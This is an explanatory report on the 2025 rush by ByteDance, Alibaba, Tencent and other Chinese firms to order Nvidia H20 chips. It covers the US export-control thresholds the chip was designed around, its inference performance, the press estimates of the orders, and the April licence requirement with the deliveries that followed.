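# The $16 Billion Rush by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Other Chinese Companies to Order Nvidia H20 Chips in 2025

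## The H20 chip and the export limits it was designed to meet

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In the first three months of 2025, Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, the e-commerce group Alibaba and the WeChat operator Tencent, reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth. In April the US government stopped deliveries by requiring a licence. It reversed course in July, but licensed sales came to only about $60 million.

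Until April 2025, the H20 was the strongest AI chip that Nvidia could sell to China without a licence. It is slow at arithmetic but very fast at reading its own memory because of how two US export rules were worded. This makes it poor at training, which builds an AI model from data, but good at much of the work of inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests.

### From the H100 to the H800

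The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the earlier rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, in October 2022. The bureau said it was worried that China would use AI models trained on advanced chips to improve its weapons and surveillance systems.

A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached two marks at once. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Its computing speed, in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the operation, also had to come to 4,800 or more. (Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles; shorter numbers allow faster but coarser arithmetic.)

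These thresholds almost exactly matched the specifications of Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100. The A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links ran at 600 gigabytes per second. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the links without reducing computing speed. It offered China the A800, with links of 400 gigabytes per second, according to a distributor's specifications in a Reuters story that The Express Tribune carried.

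The H100 followed in 2022. Nvidia (2022) gave preliminary specifications of about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and links of 900 gigabytes per second, far above both limits. For China, Nvidia made the H800, a lightly altered H100. It again changed the link speed, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as the parameter around which Nvidia designed its China chips. According to *The H20 Problem*, in which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues against the H20 exports, the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the US blocked it.

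### The 2023 limits

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its test for whether a data-centre chip needs a licence. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed from the test, which now uses two quantities. The bureau wanted to cover chips that fell below the old thresholds but were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

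Total processing performance is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the operation. The rule writes this as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS counts, in trillions per second, steps that multiply two numbers and add a third. Data sheets already count each such step as two operations, so their figures can be multiplied by the bit length without doubling them first. The rule uses the theoretical peak speed for "dense" calculation, which excludes the shortcut for tables with many zeros that doubles the advertised speed of Nvidia's chips. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest product counts.

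Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. If the rules limited only total performance, buyers could easily get around them by wiring together many small chips, each under the limit but fast for its size.

A data-centre chip falls under the rule if it meets the criteria in any one row of this table. The last two columns show whether the H20 and the H100 meet each row's criteria, using the values calculated below.

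| Paragraph of the rule | Total processing performance | Performance density | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any | no | yes |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | no | yes |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | no | no |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | no | no |

The H20 could be exported to China without a licence or notice to the bureau. For chips that did need a licence, the bureau reviewed applications for exports to China with a presumption of denial. Exporters of data-centre chips in the two "b" rows could instead notify the bureau and wait for a 25-day review to end.

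The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) and Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs* both give the H20's speed as 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 296 by 8, the bit length, gives 2,368. The 16-bit speed is 148 trillion, and 148 times 16 is also 2,368. The nearest export limit is 2,400, equivalent to 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the H20 is 1.3 percent below it.

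The full-size die in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, measures 814 square millimetres. If the H20 uses that die, its density is 2,368 divided by 814, or 2.9, which is below the limit of 3.2. Any die larger than 740 square millimetres would also keep the density below the limit.

The H20's performance density of 2.9 is well above 1.6, so the chip would have needed a licence if its total performance had reached 2,400. Its density is below 3.2 only because the chip is very large for its speed. Architects' Tech Alliance reported that Nvidia cut 41 percent of the processor cores, but the rule counts the area of the whole die, including idle parts. Cutting those cores cannot by itself explain an 85 percent fall in speed from the H100, so Nvidia must have slowed the remaining cores too.

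By the same calculation, the H100, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, has a total processing performance of 15,832 and a performance density of 19.4. Each figure is more than three times the highest threshold for that measure in the table, so Nvidia had to make the H20 far less powerful than the H100.

On 9 November 2023, about three weeks after the bureau announced the new rule, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had product samples of the H20 and two smaller chips, all set right at the limits for performance and density.

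### What the formula left out

The 2023 test covers arithmetic performance and silicon area. It doesn't limit how much data a chip can hold in its memory or how fast it can read that memory, and the rules no longer limit how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, said Nvidia "maxed out the specifications that are not controlled". The H20 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, compared with five in the H100. This memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data much faster than ordinary memory can.

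| Measure | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 | Part of the 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion | 15% | yes |
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15% | yes |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 15% | yes |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB | 120% | no |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB per second | 4.0 TB per second | 119% | no |

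The table gives the H100's memory bandwidth for the version on sale, as listed in Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*; Nvidia's preliminary figure in 2022 was 3 terabytes per second. Links between chips matter most when a developer spreads one model over many chips, as in training. The 2023 rule was looser on link speed than the earlier rule, whose limit was the only reason the H800 existed. Nvidia therefore had no reason to slow the H20's links below the H100's 900 gigabytes per second.

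### Why a slow chip can be good at inference

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, from memory. It uses each parameter for about two operations, a multiplication and an addition.

A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, and when it serves a single user, the chip must read all of it to generate each token. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it generates at most 57 tokens per second. The H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second, which limits it to 48 tokens. The H20's limit is 19 percent higher because its memory bandwidth is 19 percent higher. The H100's greater computing power doesn't help, since generating 57 tokens per second requires about 8 trillion operations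 per second, under 3 percent of the H20's capacity.

When a model reads the user's prompt, a stage engineers call prefill, the chip has all the words at once. It can fetch a parameter from memory and apply it to every word before fetching the next, so computing speed becomes the bottleneck. At theoretical peak speed, the H20 takes almost a second to process a 2,000-token prompt, and the H100 takes about a seventh of a second. According to the Institute for Progress, prefill is usually limited by processing performance, while decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer, is usually limited by memory bandwidth. Training resembles prefill because the whole text is available from the start, so the H20 is weak at training too.

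Which chip is faster at inference therefore depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. With the 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the calculations above give about 9.7 seconds for the H20 and 10.6 for the H100. With a 20,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer, as in summarizing a long document, the H20 takes about 11 seconds and the H100 about 3.5.

Serving many users at once shifts the load from memory to arithmetic, because the chip can apply each parameter to all their requests in one pass. In this simple model, arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. The thresholds are less sharp in real systems, because the chip also has to store and read a separate record of each conversation. That extra demand on memory favours the H20.

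Published comparisons of the H20 and H100 disagree because the result depends on the workload. Patel and colleagues put the H20 more than 20 percent ahead of the H100 in language-model inference. Nikkei Asia gave it "only 20% of its inference capability" and about a tenth of its power for training, without naming a workload. The hardware allows for both inference figures. The H20 would run at about 119 percent of the H100's speed on a job limited only by memory bandwidth and 15 percent on one limited only by arithmetic, with real services somewhere between. Nikkei Asia's training figure is slightly lower than the raw speeds imply.

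BestHub, a site for technical articles, reported a small test with a result near the top of that range. Running Llama2-13B, a fairly small language model, with 16 requests at a time, the H20 took longer than the H100 to produce its first token but produced the later ones faster, and its overall speed was 1.1 times the H100's. That fits the theory, but it is a single result from a setup that suits the H20.

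Some comparisons also use mismatched data-sheet figures. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts the computing performance of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, at 13 times the H20's. That figure compares the H200's speed with the zero-skipping shortcut to the H20's speed without it. On the same basis, the H200 is 6.7 times as fast.

Whether this is a gap in the rule depends on the rule's purpose. Heim accepted that the H20 is not a great training chip and that the controls still worked for training, but he objected that inference had become more important. Newer "reasoning" models write long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and developers use model output to train the next model. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* also criticized the controls for focusing on training hardware.

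The Institute for Progress also pointed out that by 2025 the US restricted high-bandwidth memory shipped as a separate component, but not the same memory attached to a chip like the H20. The think tank proposed either controlling such chips or adding memory bandwidth to the formula. The case for this is strong if the goal is to limit China's AI capacity as a whole, but weaker under the bureau's stated 2023 goal, which concerned training.

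### The upgraded version and the market before the rush

Because the rule set no limit on memory, Nvidia could keep improving the H20's memory. The Korean outlet ZDNet reported that early in 2025 Nvidia replaced the chip's original HBM3 memory with the newer HBM3E and asked the memory makers SK hynix and Micron for more supply, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025).

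Heim had heard only rumours of the new version, under the name H20E. He expected its memory bandwidth to rise from 4 to about 5 terabytes per second or more, with computing speed unchanged. Total processing performance would then stay at 2,368, and the chip's legal status would not change. In the 70-billion-parameter example, it would generate up to 71 tokens per second instead of 57.

Many of the orders in early 2025 were for this version, according to Chen's *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*, which cites the news outlet The Information, also the source of the $16 billion figure. The buyers were asking for the memory used in Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, which Nvidia could not sell them.

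The H20 already had a large market by then. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimates that Nvidia sold about one million of them in 2024, and the Institute for Progress cites a similar estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Chinese companies order more H20 chips from Nvidia for DeepSeek*, an article from heise online, also gives a figure of about one million, worth more than $12 billion. This is roughly consistent with the price of about $11,500 per chip that the Institute for Progress uses.

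These are outsiders' estimates, and Nvidia declined to give heise online any numbers. The same article cites an earlier study's estimate that Chinese companies bought fewer than half a million Nvidia AI chips that year, though the study did not mention Alibaba. According to the article, Chinese buyers at first rejected Nvidia's export versions and became interested only after the rise of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, which is hard to reconcile with a million sales in 2024. If the higher estimate is right, orders in a single quarter of 2025 were worth more than all the H20s Nvidia sold in 2024.

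## What was ordered, and why the buyers hurried

Five press reports from February to April 2025 are the main evidence for the size of the rush. Reuters published the first on 25 February. The Information reported the $16 billion figure on 2 April, and Reuters reported a higher one two weeks later in a story that The Financial Express ran as *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark* (2025). Nikkei Asia gave a figure for the number of chips on 23 April. Later that month, the Chinese business outlet Caijing reported on ByteDance's stockpile, according to Chen.

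All five reports relied on unnamed sources. Nvidia declined to comment to Reuters in April and to Nikkei Asia. The three buyers did not respond to either outlet. ByteDance called the Caijing report "untrue".

| Report | Sources | Buyers | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 25 February | six | Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance | since DeepSeek's rise in January | a significant increase, no total |
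| The Information, 2 April | two, with direct knowledge of the transactions | Chinese companies "including" the three | January to March | at least $16 billion |
| Reuters in The Financial Express, 16 April | two | Nvidia's H20 customers as a whole | since the start of the year | $18 billion |
| Nikkei Asia, 23 April | one for the number of chips, another for the value | the three | delivery ideally by the end of May | about one million chips, over $12 billion |
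| Caijing, as told by Chen, late April | unnamed, number unknown | ByteDance | existing stock, no dates | about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) |

### Why the totals differ

The Information's $16 billion figure is a minimum and covers Chinese companies in general, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. None of the reporters broke it down by buyer.

The $16 billion is a total of orders, though some later coverage treated it as money already paid. Shilov (2025), in *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*, wrote that the companies had "spent" over $16 billion. He compared this with Nvidia's average China revenue of about $4.3 billion a quarter and concluded that they had quadrupled their purchases. But that compares orders with completed sales, and the April licence requirement kept many of the orders from being completed. Still, in three months Chinese companies ordered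 almost as much as the $17 billion that Nvidia had earned in China in its whole previous fiscal year.

Reuters' $18 billion is consistent with "at least $16 billion" because it includes about two more weeks of orders. Nikkei Asia's figure is lower because it counts only three companies' rush orders. The gap of up to $4 billion between Nikkei Asia's figure and The Information's total could include other buyers' orders and the three companies' ordinary orders. One of those other buyers was DeepSeek, which had orders for many more H20s, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek Debates*.

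In May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Stratechery podcast that the company had to walk away from $15 billion in sales, according to *Nvidia to launch cheaper Blackwell AI chip for China*, a Reuters report in The Standard. This is the closest thing to an on-the-record check on the press totals. The figure is similar in size, but it doesn't confirm them because Huang may have included sales that Nvidia only expected.

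Caijing's figure is for chips in stock, and it is hard to believe that they were all H20s. At $12,000 a chip, $13.7 billion would buy about 1.1 million H20s, more than analysts think Nvidia sold to all of China in 2024. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance acquired about 230,000 Nvidia AI chips of all kinds that year (cited by Zuhair in *NVIDIA's H20 AI Accelerators Are Reportedly Facing A Shortage In China*). A later press report, summarized by de Sa-Mota (2026) in *AI Daily*, put ByteDance's Nvidia spending for all of 2025 at roughly 85 billion yuan. If ByteDance did hold 100 billion yuan worth of chips, it must have built up much of that stock in earlier years and from other models.

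### How many chips the money would buy

Nikkei Asia's figures of $12 billion and one million chips work out to about $12,000 a chip. At that price, $16 billion would buy about 1.3 million chips, and $18 billion would buy 1.5 million.

The price per chip is approximate because Nikkei Asia got the number of chips from one person and their total value from another. Other reports gave similar prices. Reuters' sources said in May that the H20 had sold for $10,000 to $12,000. Zuhair relayed a Chinese report of about 100,000 yuan, or $13,700. When distributors first took pre-orders, they expected to charge $12,000 to $15,000, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market*. At $10,000 to $15,000 each, $16 billion would buy about 1.07 million to 1.6 million chips.

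Many of the orders were for the upgraded H20. If that version cost more, the estimate moves towards the lower end, but its price per chip is unclear. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H20 Sales Restart Sparks Buzz* (2025) gives a distributor's quote of 1.25 million yuan for the version with 141 gigabytes of memory, almost the same as in early March. That must be the price of a server, which normally holds eight of these chips. It comes to about $21,000 per chip, but this includes the rest of the server and the distributor's margin, so the chip itself cost less.

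If the average chip in the orders cost $15,000, the total would be closer to 1.1 million chips than 1.3 million. But Nikkei Asia's $12 billion may already include upgraded chips at their higher price, in which case $12,000 is the average for the mix and the estimate of 1.3 million doesn't change.

### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

In January 2025 DeepSeek launched a free assistant and a model that it said rivalled the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Investors worried that cheaper AI might need fewer Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

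Chinese companies' H20 orders surged in February, which Reuters attributed to booming demand for DeepSeek's low-cost models, according to its later summary in The Standard. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so other companies can run the models on their own servers, which requires chips for inference. Tencent began adding DeepSeek to WeChat in February, and Nikkei Asia reported that this greatly increased Tencent's need for computing power.

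*DeepSeek Debates* explains why DeepSeek's models are cheap to run and why that might not reduce chip sales. DeepSeek compresses the record a model keeps of each conversation, which cuts the memory needed for that record by about 93 percent, so each request needs less hardware. But when something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Patel, Kourabi and their co-authors thought the idea was overhyped but closer to reality than the fear of a chip glut. They wrote that by the end of January the new models had already affected H100 and H200 prices.

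The H20 was well placed to benefit because its fast memory suits inference and Chinese companies could buy it legally. TrendForce, citing the news service Cailian Press, reported that H20 prices rebounded sharply in February and that shortages were widespread by March.

### The signs of a coming ban

Chinese buyers had reason to worry about restrictions on the H20 well before DeepSeek became famous. By January 2025, US officials had been discussing restrictions for more than half a year, Lennart Heim told Reuters in a story carried by Arab News. Hawkins, Koc and Leonard (2025) reported in *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* that some of President Biden's National Security Council staff wanted to restrict the chip before they left office, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo declined. Nikkei Asia's sources said that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing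 for a cutoff in 2024.

The warnings became public in late January. On 20 January, President Trump ordered a review of export controls. On 29 January, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, asking that the review consider restricting exports of the H20. They argued that DeepSeek had used the chip extensively, and they wanted the government to restrict chips designed for inference as well as those for training.

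At his confirmation hearing the same day, Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, promised to be "very strong" on chip controls. Bloomberg then reported that Trump officials were considering curbs on the H20. *Trump officials discuss tighter curbs on Nvidia's China sales*, The Edge Malaysia's copy of the story, reports that the talks were at a very early stage and a decision was probably far off. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 6.9 percent.

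On 24 February, the day before Reuters reported the jump in orders, Hawkins and her colleagues wrote that the administration was still considering the curbs and that new rules could take months. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, predicted on the company's 26 February earnings call that China's share of shipments would stay roughly the same "absent any change in regulations", as Fortune (2025) reported.

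In *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, Feng and Allyn (2025) reported that by early April people in the chip industry widely expected curbs, but that the administration had dropped the plan after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. A buyer following the news could therefore be fairly sure that a ban was under discussion, but not sure whether or when it would come.

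### The rush of 2023

Chinese companies had rushed to order Nvidia chips before. In August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had placed orders worth $5 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Inquirer's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023). About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s, the export version of the A100, for delivery that year. The other $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. Data Center Dynamics (2023) attributed the orders to stockpiling by companies that feared new US rules would also cover the A800.

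US export rules announced in October 2023 put the orders for 2024 at risk. Lim (2023), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reported in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* that Chinese companies had already ordered more than $5 billion worth of chips for 2024. Nvidia had filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders early, before the rules were due to take effect in mid-November. On 24 October it disclosed that the US government had put the rules into force immediately.

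Chips that had arrived before the ban remained useful. After the ban, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for "at least a couple more generations", the South China Morning Post reported. The lesson for buyers in 2025 was that an order would protect them only if the chips arrived before a new rule took effect, and that the government might not allow the expected notice period.

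Large advance orders are not always a sign of fear, though. Nvidia responded to the 2023 report by saying that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centres and often order many months ahead (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*).

### Demand or stockpiling?

Reuters' sources in February attributed the 2025 orders to DeepSeek, while The Information and Nikkei Asia put more weight on the expected ban. Shilov suggested a third cause, the "AI diffusion rule" that the Biden administration had issued in its last week. But Hawkins and her colleagues described that rule, which capped chip exports by country, as separate from the proposed curbs on Nvidia's China chips.

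The best evidence for stockpiling is the delivery schedule. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent wanted about a year's supply delivered, ideally, by the end of May. A company that only needed more computing power would normally spread deliveries over the year as it built data centres to house the chips. Shilov also noted that the orders grew even though some AI infrastructure in China was unused.

A rough calculation supports this. If Nvidia sold about $12 billion worth of H20s in 2024, it averaged $3 billion a quarter. Even if DeepSeek had doubled China's needs overnight, a quarter's supply would have cost $6 billion, leaving at least $10 billion of the first-quarter orders for later use. Some of this could be the ordinary advance ordering that Nvidia described in 2023, but it is a large amount to explain without the threat of a ban.

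The timing of the orders does little to show whether DeepSeek or fear of export curbs drove them. The companies' preparations in 2024 came before DeepSeek's breakthrough, so DeepSeek cannot have caused them. The jump in orders came after it, but DeepSeek's assistant and the first reports of H20 curbs appeared within about two weeks of each other. DeepSeek's success increased Chinese demand for H20s and also made curbs more likely, because the House committee's leaders used it as an argument for restricting the chip.

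What buyers did with the chips should better show whether they were hoarding or short of computing power, since a company that was short would have no chips to spare. According to Caijing, Tencent bought about 2 billion yuan worth of chips from ByteDance in the first quarter, mostly H20s, partly to run its chatbot Yuanbao. At $12,000 each, that would be up to 23,000 chips. If this is true, ByteDance had more chips than it needed at the time and Tencent had too few. But ByteDance denied the story, and Caijing also reported that ByteDance regularly offers a little under a tenth of its computing power for sale through its cloud business.

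Lau's comments to analysts in May, which KrASIA published, are firmer evidence because he made them on the record. He said Tencent's stockpile of high-end chips was enough to train models for "a few more generations", nearly the same thing he had said in 2023. But he also said that chips were in short supply and that Tencent had given its chip-rental business lower priority to keep chips for its own services, such as advertising.

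The two motives are compatible, and the evidence supports both. DeepSeek gave the companies a reason to want more H20s in 2025 than in 2024, and the expected ban gave them a reason to want the chips by May. A Chinese technology executive defended buying early, telling Nikkei Asia, "After all, it wasn't banned at the time". After the April restrictions, an executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba said the companies were "very calm" because they had prepared.

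### More orders than Nvidia could fill

By March buyers were struggling to get the chip. *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* describes a client notice that Reuters saw under the name of H3C, one of China's largest server makers. According to the notice, H3C had almost run out of H20s and expected new shipments by mid-April, but supply after 20 April was uncertain. H3C would give priority to long-standing customers whose orders earned it higher margins.

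After the story appeared, H3C told Reuters that neither the company nor any of its departments had issued the notice. Its origin remains unclear, but a distributor of AI servers separately told Reuters that H20s were scarce. Suppliers had promised chips to the distributor and then, when it came time to buy, said they had already sold them to others at higher prices.

Nvidia's production rate helps explain the shortage. *DeepSeek Debates* puts output at just over one million H20s in the nine months to the end of January, or about 110,000 a month. At that rate, Nvidia would have made about 560,000 chips between the start of January and the end of May, a little over half of what ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent alone wanted by then. To meet the deadline, it would have needed a large stock or much faster production. Wccftech, relaying a Chinese site, reported that Nvidia expected six-month delays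 on many orders because its manufacturer, TSMC, was busy with newer chips. The report is weakly sourced, but a delay of that length is plausible given the production figures.

The Information called Nvidia's position a dilemma, since the orders were a windfall only if it could deliver before new restrictions. To make more H20s, Nvidia had to buy memory and manufacturing capacity in advance for a chip it had designed for China. If a ban came before delivery, it would have few other customers for the chips, because buyers elsewhere could get faster ones. If it held back production and the ban came late or never, it would lose sales. According to two of Reuters' sources, major Chinese cloud companies still expected in mid-April to receive H20s by the end of the year.

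## The April licence requirement and how much was delivered

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s between 27 January 2025, the start of its fiscal first quarter, and 9 April, when the US government told it that further exports to China would need a licence. That is about 29 percent of the reported $16 billion in orders, or some 380,000 chips at $12,000 each. The notice came the same day the press reported that the White House had shelved its plan for curbs.

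### From the dinner to the disclosure

On Friday 4 April, Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Two people with knowledge of the plan told the reporters Feng and Allyn that officials were ready to restrict the H20 as early as the following week. Feng and Allyn wrote on 9 April that the White House had put the plan on hold after the dinner. One source linked the change to Nvidia's promise of new US investments in AI data centres. Another person said the regulatory process was already running late, partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was short of staff after federal cuts.

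The government told Nvidia about the licence requirement on the same day. The reporters' sources may have been out of date, or they may have meant a published rule, which the White House could shelve while the Commerce Department used a faster method.

The notice stayed private for six days. On 11 April the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2025), wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, urging him to restrict the H20 quickly because Chinese orders had surged. The group was apparently unaware that his department had already acted.

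On 14 April, the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia announced the same day that it planned to build up to $500 billion worth of AI servers in the US over four years. Its investment promises may have delayed the requirement, but only very briefly.

Nvidia disclosed the requirement in a securities filing on 15 April and estimated that it would take up to $5.5 billion in charges. US securities rules generally give companies four business days to report a major event, and Nvidia filed on the fourth. Nvidia's shares fell about 6 percent in after-hours trading. The Commerce Department then confirmed that the requirement also covered rival AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips, according to Nellis and Freifeld's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

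Nvidia did not warn at least some of its biggest Chinese customers about the licence requirement, two people told Reuters in a story carried by The Financial Express, and its own sales team in China did not seem to know about it either. Intel apparently alerted its Chinese clients sooner, telling them the week before that some of its AI chips would need a licence, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*. Even customers who inferred from Intel's message that Nvidia's H20 would also need a licence could have done little, because Nvidia could no longer ship it.

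### A licence requirement by letter

The US government usually changes its export controls by publishing a rule in the Federal Register, its official journal, as it did in 2022 and 2023. For the H20 it seems to have used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement only on the company that receives it. Any such letters to Nvidia and AMD are private, but the law firm Miller & Chevalier, in *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025), inferred their use from the two companies' disclosures.

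The likely legal basis is paragraph (b) of BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. It lets the bureau tell an individual company that it needs a licence to export an item, even one that needs no licence under the ordinary rules, if the bureau sees an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up in a restricted use, such as a Chinese supercomputer. The notice must come from the deputy assistant secretary for export administration or someone acting at that official's direction. It can be oral if a signed letter follows within two working days.

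Paragraph (b) refers to exports "to a certain end-user", but the H20 requirement was broader. According to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), its quarterly report to US regulators, the requirement applied to all of China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to other countries under US arms embargoes. It also applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in those places, so ByteDance could not avoid it by having H20s delivered to a data centre in another country. The bureau must have read the paragraph broadly or also relied on other powers.

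Under this regulation, the bureau presumes it should deny licences for most exports to China, although a licence requirement is not formally a ban. It reviews some applications case by case, for example when a foreign product that needs no licence does the same job. The factors it considers include "contract sanctity", or respect for existing contracts. That gave Nvidia an argument for shipping the orders it had accepted, but the government granted no H20 licences until August.

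Miller & Chevalier thought the bureau probably chose a letter to act fast and prevent stockpiling while it worked on a new policy. The Institute for Progress cites the controls on high-bandwidth memory as an example of the danger of moving slowly. Plans for those controls leaked nearly six months before they took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, complained on the *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the H20 notice gave the company no grace period to sell existing stock. However, months of public debate about a ban had already given buyers time to place their orders.

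### What the letter covered

The requirement applied to the H20 and to any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two. The 2023 test had not included either measure.

Intel told its clients that a chip needed a licence if its memory bandwidth was at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, its input and output bandwidth was at least 1,100, or the two together were at least 1,700. The H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the first limit. Its input and output bandwidth of 900 is below the second limit, but the combined figure of 4,900 is nearly three times the third.

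Nvidia had answered the 2022 and 2023 rules with slower chips, but this time Huang told investors that it could not reduce Hopper, the H20's generation, any further. Assuming that the government applied the same thresholds to Nvidia as to Intel, the reason is that a compliant H20 would be slow at inference as well as training. With memory bandwidth just under 1,400 gigabytes per second, it would generate at most 20 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 57 for the real H20. Nvidia would also have to cut the bandwidth of the chip's links to about 300 gigabytes per second to stay under the combined limit.

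### The supercomputer risk

The government said it required the licence because Chinese buyers might use H20s in a supercomputer, a use that US rules have restricted since 2022. The rules define a supercomputer as a system that can reach at least 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers or 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers, and that fits within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

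The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach this speed, based on the chip's rate of 74 trillion operations per second in TF32, a shortened number format that Nvidia offers for AI work. With full 32-bit numbers, the H20 performs 44 trillion, so it would take about 4,500 chips. The think tank estimated that 2,700 chips in standard racks would occupy about 15,000 cubic feet. At the same density, 4,500 would occupy about 26,000, still well within the size limit.

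Either number is a small fraction of the chips ordered. The buyers would have had to split 1.3 million H20s into nearly 500 separate clusters by the think tank's count, or about 300 by the full 32-bit measure, to keep any cluster from counting as a supercomputer. Companies prefer large clusters because training works better when many chips are closely connected.

Before April, the supercomputer rule required a licence for the H20 only if the exporter knew or had reason to believe that the buyer would use the chips in a supercomputer. The letter removed that condition, so Nvidia needed a licence whatever the buyer intended.

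The Institute for Progress also argued that Tencent had probably built an H20 supercomputer. Tencent's published instructions for its Hunyuan-Large model mention H20s, and the think tank calculated that training the model on fewer than 2,700 of them would have taken at least four months. This evidence is weak because the instructions cover only fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training. The size of the orders is stronger evidence. Under this definition, almost any large AI data centre is a supercomputer, so the stated risk was a reason to stop nearly all big H20 sales.

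### How many chips the buyers received

Nvidia (2025) gave three figures in its 28 May results that together allow an estimate of deliveries. The chip numbers and percentages in this table are rounded.

| Nvidia's figure | Value | Chips at $12,000 each | Share of $16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales from 27 January until the cutoff on 9 April | $4.6 billion | 380,000 | 29% |
| H20s it could not ship by 27 April | $2.5 billion | 210,000 | 16% |
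| Expected H20 sales lost from 28 April to 27 July | $8.0 billion | 670,000 | 50% |
| Total | $15.1 billion | 1.26 million | 94% |

The total is close to the reported orders, which makes the press figures more believable, but the two cover slightly different sets of chips. The orders date from January to March, so the $4.6 billion leaves out any chips that Nvidia delivered against them before 27 January. It also includes chips that customers ordered in 2024. These probably outweigh the early deliveries, because orders surged only in February and Nvidia can take months to fill one. The share of the rush orders that Nvidia delivered is therefore more likely to be below 29 percent than above it.

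The $8.0 billion is a forecast, not a count of orders. In the transcript of Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress first described it as orders planned for the quarter and later as "a possibility". She also said Nvidia had orders for later periods that it could not fill, so the full order book may have been larger than $15.1 billion.

Huang's remark about walking away from $15 billion in sales can be read the same way. If he meant only lost sales, adding the $4.6 billion that Nvidia did sell would bring the total to $19.6 billion, of which Nvidia delivered 23 percent. The $4.6 billion is 26 percent of the $18 billion in orders that Reuters reported.

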